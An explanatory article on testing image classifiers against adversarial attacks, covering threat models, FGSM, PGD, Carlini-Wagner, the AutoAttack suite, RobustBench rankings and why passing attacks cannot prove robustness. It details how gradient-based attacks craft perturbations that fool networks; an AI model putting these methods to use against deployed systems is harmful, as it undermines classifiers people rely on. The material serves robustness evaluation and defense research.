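# Testing neural networks against known adversarial attacks: what the results can and cannot establish

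## What a robustness test measures

A robustness test measures how often a neural network still gives the right answer when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The tester takes a set of inputs with known answers and runs one or more attacks on each. An attack is an algorithm that searches for an alteration that makes the model answer incorrectly. The tester then counts the inputs that the model still gets right.

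Image classifiers have been the main test case for more than a decade. A classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x*, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, which are adjusted during training to reduce a loss. The loss is a single number that is small when the correct label *y* gets a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number used to compute it, whether the loss rises or falls when that number increases slightly, and how fast. A developer trains the network by computing the gradient with respect to the parameters and changing them slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead compute the gradient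 with respect to the pixels and change the image slightly to raise the loss, without altering the parameters.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Two groups published attacks on neural networks in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, studied how malware gets past a detector. The group followed the gradient of detectors for malicious PDF files, and a linear detector almost always passed a malicious file once they had added 5 to 10 keywords to it. *Intriguing properties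 of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) studied what image networks had learned, by looking for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The changes were almost invisible, although by Biggio and Roli's account the group had expected to see the object or its background visibly altered. The paper coined the name "adversarial examples" and reported that many images made against one network also caused errors in networks trained separately.

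Adversarial changes affect a classifier far more than random noise does. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, random noise made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". A robustness test has to search for these worst cases because random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a tester who tries a million random inputs on a system that fails one time in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

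### The threat model

The tester must specify in advance what the attacker is allowed to do, because that determines whether an altered input counts against the model. This specification is called the threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

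The most common threat model for images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The attacker's goal is any wrong label. (A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, as when Szegedy and colleagues altered unrelated photographs until the network labelled every one "ostrich".) The attacker is white-box, with full access to the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with an old rule from cryptography, that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

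In this threat model, the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, but none by more than 8/255. An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and testers usually divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The limit therefore lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

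The limit itself, 8/255, is the perturbation budget, and papers write it as ε (epsilon). The rule for measuring the size of a change is the norm. If δ is the list of changes to the individual values, the two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first, l-infinity, is the largest change to any single value. The second, l2, is the straight-line distance between the two images. The choice matters because a limit on one can allow changes that a limit on the other forbids. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker can move one colour value by half its range under the l2 budget, but not under the l-infinity budget. The l-infinity budget allows all 3,072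 values to move by 8/255, which produces an l2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 budget.

Croce and colleagues took the 8/255 budget from earlier papers, which had chosen it so that an image's true label should stay the same under any allowed change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this budget is unrealistically large, because even simple detection algorithms pick out the altered images almost perfectly. That is a fair point about real attackers, who may have to get past a detector, but it does not change whether the classifier's own answer is right. The convention has held, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still tests its models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

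### True and measured robust accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. For *n* images, writing **1**[·] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if not,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

True robust accuracy puts a worst case inside the average:

$$\text{true robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big],$$

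where $x_i + \delta$ must also be a valid image. The minimum is 1 only if the model gives the right label under every allowed change, and a single bad change turns it into 0. So the average runs over images, as in ordinary accuracy, but no averaging takes place over changes. A model that answers correctly on all but one of the allowed versions of a picture gets no credit for that picture.

Nobody can compute this number by brute force. Even if colour values could change only in whole steps, an image with no values near 0 or 255 would have 17 possibilities for each of its 3,072 values, and the count of allowed versions would have about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

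What a test reports is measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still gets right after the attacks that the tester ran. The formula is the same, except that the minimum covers only the changes that the attacks tried. If those include the option of changing nothing, then

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy}.$$

A robustness test shows only that the network classifies an image correctly under the attacks used, so the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but not lower. A better attack can bring the measurement down towards the true value by finding failures that the other attacks missed.

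Attacks usually maximize the loss, or a similar score, over the allowed changes and then check whether the predicted label has flipped. Whether the prediction is correct gives a search little guidance, because it stays constant until the label flips and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The average of this worst-case loss is also a measure of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues list it as one. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defense, aims to make this average small by generating adversarial examples during training and training the network on them.

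The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is large even for models built to be robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking. Under the 8/255 threat model, they average 87.49% ordinary accuracy and 53.44% measured robust accuracy. The defenses also lower ordinary accuracy. The best undefended model reaches 99.50% on unaltered images, though part of that difference comes from the defended models' weaker network designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design, the defended models lose 7.59 points on average. The most robust of the 98, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), adds a filtering step to a network that had already gone through adversarial training. It classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% under attack.

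### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and the robustness curve

An attack can search for failures in one of two ways. A fixed-budget attack looks for any failure within a given distance ε of the original input. Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack did this by lowering the detector's suspicion score as far as possible while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the smallest change that causes a failure. Szegedy and colleagues' attack did this by minimizing $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r) = l$ for a chosen wrong label *l*.

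Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed budget for security work. An attacker who may change a file by a certain amount gains nothing by changing it less, and would rather have a confident wrong answer than a borderline one. If an example has only just crossed the line between two labels, the defender can also stop it by moving the detection threshold slightly. Finding the smallest change that fools a model is more useful for studying how sensitive the model is.

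The results of a minimum-norm attack also give measured robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose the attack is run on five images. The model already misclassifies one, and the others fail at changes of 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 20/255. Measured robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. A plot of robust accuracy against the budget ε is called a robustness curve (also "security evaluation curve" or "robustness evaluation curve"). At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. The true curve can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A tester with a fixed-budget attack can plot the curve by repeating the test at several budgets. Biggio and colleagues plotted an early version, which showed the share of malicious PDFs that a detector missed as the number of added keywords went from 0 to 50.

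The curve matters because testing at one budget can give the wrong ranking. Biggio and Roli draw two hypothetical classifiers, one more accurate on unaltered inputs and the other more accurate under strong attack, so the better choice depends on the attack's strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with comparisons of attacks, which may do well at one ε and poorly at another. Reducing the curve to the area under it is also a problem, because the area depends partly on the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, where the curve starts. Areas are therefore not comparable between models that differ in that accuracy.

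### A test from start to finish

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to follow one test from start to finish. Its best model held the CIFAR-10 record before Amini and colleagues improved on it.

The threat model comes first, and here it is the one described above: any wrong label, white-box access, l-infinity changes of at most 8/255.

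Then the tester chooses the inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A smaller sample takes less compute but gives a noisier result. The introductory example in RobustBench's software package loads 50 images and a model with a measured robust accuracy of 59.53%. With 50 randomly chosen images, the result would typically differ from that figure by about 7 points, compared with half a point for 10,000 images. The example is meant to show that the code works, and its results shouldn't be used to rank models.

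Before any attack, the tester records which unmodified images the model classifies correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' model classified 9,368 of 10,000 correctly, or 93.68%.

The test used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence. Each later attack gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image survives only if all four fail on it. Reporting each attack separately, or averaging over them, would overstate the model's robustness. For example, if two attacks each fail on 70% of the images but break different ones, only 40% survive both.

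For each success, the tester then checks that the altered image differs from the original by no more than 8/255 at any value, that all values still lie between 0 and 1, and that the model gives the wrong label when run on the final image. An altered image that breaks the limits may reveal something about the model, but as Carlini and colleagues insist, it does not refute a claim about changes within them.

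The last step is to count the images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. Here there were 7,371 out of 10,000, a measured robust accuracy of 73.71%. Of the other 2,629, the model got 632 wrong without any attack, so the attacks caused 1,997 errors. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the failure it seeks, depends on which images count as attempts. It is 26.29% over all 10,000 images, as in Cinà and colleagues' formula, and 21.3% over the 9,368 that the model classified correctly before the attacks. A success rate is therefore hard to compare with others unless its denominator is given. Both conventions are in use. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, first counts the correctly classified images, and gets 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 for its three robust CIFAR-10 models.

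Bartoldson and colleagues also examined the 2,629 altered images that their model misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the images, and the team counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 images invalid because the attack had blurred away the object or produced what looked like a different one. Leaving these out raises the model's score to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only four judges, and three of them had helped make the model. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption behind 8/255, that no allowed change alters the true label, and it suggests that a perfect classifier would score below 100% on this test. The same 727 images can't be subtracted from another model's failures, because AutoAttack generates new altered images for each model.

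## How a collection of attacks searches for failures

Most attacks in a standard test use the gradient of a loss to decide how to change the image. They differ mainly in how many steps they take and which loss they use.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

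Here *L* is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108.

This is the best possible change if the classifier is linear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have average size *m*. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε*mn*, which is about 96*m* for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. Random moves of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out, and with equal-sized weights they would typically shift the score by less than 2*m*. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, which would explain why they have such large effects. In their tests, FGSM at a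 budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack at the same budget made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

For a deep network, though, the gradient at the original image shows how the loss changes only near that image. A few steps away the gradient may point in a different direction, and a one-step attack doesn't recompute it. Surviving FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

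### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one. Under an l-infinity budget, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where η is the step size and *P* is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For l-infinity this just means cutting each value back to its limits. Take the red value of 100 again, with a step size of 2/255. Four steps up bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down, which FGSM does not allow. (The name says "descent" because the method usually minimizes something. Here it climbs.)

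The search can start at the original image or at a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several random points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called PGD the most popular white-box attack of the time. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

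where $z_j$ is the network's score for label *j* and $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

### A margin and a distance: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label *t*. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the l2 version as

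$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ 0\Big),$$

with $x'$ restricted to valid images. The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second is the margin by which the target label trails the highest-scoring other label.

Suppose an image has scores of 12 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", and the target is "dog". The margin is 6. Once the score for "dog" reaches the highest other score, the second term is zero and only the distance is left to reduce, so the search moves back towards the original image. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small, the search stays too close to the original to reach the target label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of *c*, which makes it slow.

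Szegedy and colleagues had worked on the same problem using the cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner's margin version broke defensive distillation, which had withstood both FGSM and the older attack. Testers can also use a margin as the loss inside PGD, in the untargeted form $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong. The cross-entropy, by contrast, can rise while the answer stays correct, because many wrong labels can each gain a little probability without any of them overtaking the correct one.

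### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

A tester who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness results to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and replaced both.

In a first experiment, PGD with momentum was run for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, on robust networks for CIFAR-10 and for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The loss soon levelled off except at extremely small step sizes, which did no better in the end. A large number of steps therefore does not show that an attack is strong.

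Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and moves to small ones to refine the best point found. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each move combines the new step, at a weight of 0.75, with the previous move, at a weight of 0.25. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

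- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first one, the algorithm keeps the step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it restarts the search from the best point so far. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a longer run spends longer exploring.

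Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with 54.00% of images still correctly classified after Auto-PGD and 54.84% after the best single PGD version. The main advantage is that users don't have to guess the step size, since the best fixed value varied from network to network. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think steps this large amount to a partly random search, which helps where the gradients are misleading.

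### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The cross-entropy is a problem because it depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores 12, 6 and 2 are multiplied by 100, the network still answers "cat", but the probability of "dog" is now about $e^{-600}$, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient also becomes exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 network by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of the network's answers. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

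Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. ("Logits" is another name for the scores.) With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$, it is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

For the scores 12, 6 and 2, this gives (6 − 12)/(12 − 2) = −0.6, and multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the result. The numerator is the margin between the correct label and its closest rival. The plain margin loss depends on scale. On some networks it left up to 21 percentage points more images unbroken than DLR did, and it was never more than 5 points better.

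A targeted version aims at one wrong label *t*:

$$L_{\text{DLR},\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}.$$

The denominator has to change because, with the original one, the numerator for a target in third place would always equal minus the denominator. The loss would then stay at −1 however the image changed.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks, with settings that Croce and Hein fixed in advance for every network and dataset.

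The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps aimed at any wrong label. The second is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong labels there are. Aiming at labels one by one costs more but finds more: on the CIFAR and ImageNet networks that Croce and Hein tried, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, by as much as 12 points. (ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

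The third attack is Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which Croce and Hein had introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it approximates the boundary between two labels as flat and moves towards it. The original version has to consider the boundary with every other label, which takes too much memory on a dataset with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version with nine target labels. FAB follows the gradients of the scores, so it avoids the problem with the cross-entropy.

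The fourth is the Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs only the network's scores, not its gradients (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019). It picks a square patch at a random position, shifts the colours there to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and every attempt uses the full budget (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

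The tester supplies the network, the images, the norm and ε, and nobody adjusts the other settings for the network being tested. This matters because developers usually test their own defenses, and a poorly chosen step size gives a defense a higher score. An image on which every attack fails goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

Each of the four attacks fails badly on some networks. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, that Croce and Hein measured in 2020 for four CIFAR-10 networks. The first column names the developers, who had published the networks as robust in 2019 or 2020. The budget was 0.031 for the network by Xiao and colleagues and 8/255 (0.0314) for the others.

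| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

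A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that Pang and colleagues' network was the most robust ever built, but the targeted DLR attack made it misclassify every image. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB found no failures and the Square Attack did best, because the network's scores jump abruptly as the image changes and gradients are of little use. On Chan and colleagues' network, the two Auto-PGD attacks succeeded on nearly every image, while the Square Attack left 71% correctly classified. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. Across all the deterministic networks in the 2020 tests, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

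### Why the results are combined image by image

The last row of the table shows a second benefit of using different attacks. FAB alone left 31.19% of images correctly classified and the DLR attack left 33.61%, but all four attacks together left 29.35% because they succeeded on partly different images.

A small example makes the counting clear. Take ten images that a network classifies correctly, and three attacks:

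| Attack | Images broken | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| C | 1, 4 | 8 |
| All three, combined per image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

For six of the ten images, at least one attack found an altered version, within the budget, that the network gets wrong. Only images 7 to 10 survived every attack, so the measured robust accuracy is 40%. Reporting only the best single attack would give 60%, because the network still classifies six images correctly under that attack, and averaging over the attacks would give 70%. Both figures are too high because they include successes on images that another attack has already shown to be vulnerable.

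Running the attacks in sequence gives the same 40% with less computation. A runs on all ten images and breaks three, B runs on the remaining seven and breaks three more, and C runs on the last four and breaks none. The log for C reads "0 out of 4", although C breaks two of the ten images when it runs alone. The count for a later attack in a sequence is therefore a poor measure of its strength. The introductory example in RobustBench's software package, from Croce and colleagues, includes such a log. The network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss breaks 19 of them, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss breaks 1 of the remaining 27.

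DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged results over attacks instead of counting the worst case for each image, and Croce and colleagues list this among its shortcomings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the per-image worst case over FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and a Carlini-Wagner attack, and gives AutoAttack results separately. Using the per-image worst case is right, but three of those four attacks are versions of the same gradient search, so they are likely to miss many of the same failures.

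### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to check published claims about more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. They used the original networks where they could and otherwise retrained them with the developers' code. They ran the same attacks with the same settings on each deterministic network and compared the result with the published figure at the same ε. They used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

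Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to zero. The one exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had measured with an attack that required far more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

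AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published figures fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them in 17th and 22nd place. Both ended up below a plain adversarially trained network from 2018, which scored 44.04%, so the published figures would have misled anyone choosing a method to build on.

Croce and Hein also tested randomized defenses, whose output for the same image can vary from run to run. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step to account for this variation. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can make them fail. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

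The comparison is incomplete because several developers did not reply or could not supply their networks. Some of the published figures also came from only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of a point or two but not a drop of 30 points. The low scores are hard to dispute because each failure is an actual altered image within the budget. The high scores are less certain, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

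### RobustBench

RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for a public ranking, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. To enter, a developer needs a publicly available paper describing the method and must share the trained network, though not necessarily publicly. The maintainers can temporarily list a network using the developer's own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their ranking. The first kind has gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for example because it rounds the input to a few levels. The second uses randomness when it classifies, which makes gradients noisy and requires a different definition of robust accuracy. The third runs an optimization procedure on each input before answering, and computing gradients through that procedure is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.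 Unless they come with a mathematical proof, such defenses often block the standard attacks without making the network much more robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Croce and colleagues accept that these restrictions may bias the ranking, and say they will lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for these defenses.

A network can meet all the conditions and still get too high a score. The known case is Xiao and colleagues' network, whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and repeating the Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered that to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever the Square Attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, since an attack without gradients should not normally do better than attacks that use them. The leaderboard also has a column for the best-known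 robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack and any other attacks combined.

That column affects which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. In July 2026, Bunzel listed Amini and colleagues' network first, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. The undated model table in Croce and colleagues' software package gives the same network 73.10%, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. The 73.10% is probably the best-known figure, because the table uses best-known figures for the three leading networks of 2021, such as 66.56% where AutoAttack alone had given 66.58%. If so, other attacks have succeeded on about 218 more of the 10,000 test images than AutoAttack did, and Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network is the most robust on the available evidence.

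On ImageNet, RobustBench uses a smaller l-infinity budget of 4/255. The leader in July 2026 was another network by Amini and colleagues, with an AutoAttack score of 62.12% and ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. The only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at this budget in 2020 scored 27.6%. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, so progress has stalled, or at least developers have stopped submitting.

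## What a passed test proves

For each image in a robustness test, either at least one attack finds an adversarial example or all the attacks fail.

An adversarial example proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, and anyone with a copy of the network can quickly check it, however the attacker found it. If the attacks find no adversarial example, the image may have none within the budget, or the attacks may have missed one. The test result is the same in both cases.

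The difference arises because an attacker needs only one allowed change that works, while a claim of robustness covers every allowed change. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022) lists this among six advantages that attackers have over defenders. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### A bound in one direction

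Take one image $x_i$. Let $A_i$ be the set of all changes that the threat model allows, and $T_i$ the changes that the attacks tried. Since $T_i$ is only a part of $A_i$, the worst result in $T_i$ can't be worse than the worst result in $A_i$:

$$\min_{\delta\in A_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in T_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

Averaging both sides over the images gives the inequality between true and measured robust accuracy. Adding an attack enlarges $T_i$, which can turn a 1 into a 0 on the right-hand side but never a 0 into a 1, so measured robust accuracy either falls or stays the same. This assumes that the network is deterministic, the images stay the same, and the tester still counts earlier successful attacks. A tester who reruns an attack from new random starting points and reports only the second run may well get a higher figure.

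Bartoldson and colleagues measured 73.71%, so their network's true robust accuracy on those 10,000 images is at most 73.71%. The test sets no lower limit above zero.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. Finding *n* failing inputs shows only that at least *n* exist, while a security guarantee requires confidence that at most *n* exist. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They considered testing sufficient to expose the flaws of networks at the time, which broke very easily, but expected that to change as defenses improved.

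Their post then goes too far when it introduces CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks and defenses. They write that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which contradicts their own argument. A reliable implementation makes it unlikely that a bug in the attack explains the high score, but a different attack might still succeed.

### Why nobody can check every change

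If a tester could try every allowed change, measured and true robust accuracy would be equal. But a CIFAR-10 image has about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions, and AutoAttack checks roughly 7,000 of them. Even a computer that had checked a billion billion versions per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$.

The problem is harder for neural networks than for linear classifiers because a network's units are not linear. A linear classifier that chooses between two labels has just as many versions of an input to check, but FGSM finds the worst one in a single step. The most common unit in neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, *z*) for an input *z*, so it passes positive values on unchanged (on) and replaces negative ones with zero (off). If someone knew which ReLUs were on and which were off, the rest of the network would be linear, and standard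 methods could quickly find an adversarial example or rule one out, but *n* ReLUs have $2^n$ possible on-off patterns.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input within given limits can make a ReLU network produce an output within given limits is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, which is a reason to think that no fast method can answer the question for all ReLU networks.

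The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

$$1-\max\big(0,\ 1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big).$$

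The value of a clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if all three are false. "Not *c*" is written as 1 − *c*. The network then adds up the clause values. With 50 clauses, its output can reach 50 only if some input satisfies every clause, so a fast way to decide whether the network can output 50 would also solve the puzzle quickly.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof, one of which concerned inputs that are neither exactly 0 nor exactly 1. The result still holds, even for networks with just one layer between input and output. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of on-off patterns.

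In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved the corresponding results for adversarial examples. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ε of a given image is NP-complete, and deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is itself a quickly checkable proof that one exists, but there is no known kind of proof that is always short when none exists. Because the first problem is NP-complete, every deterministic polynomial-time attack will miss existing adversarial examples on some networks, unless all NP problems can be solved in polynomial time.

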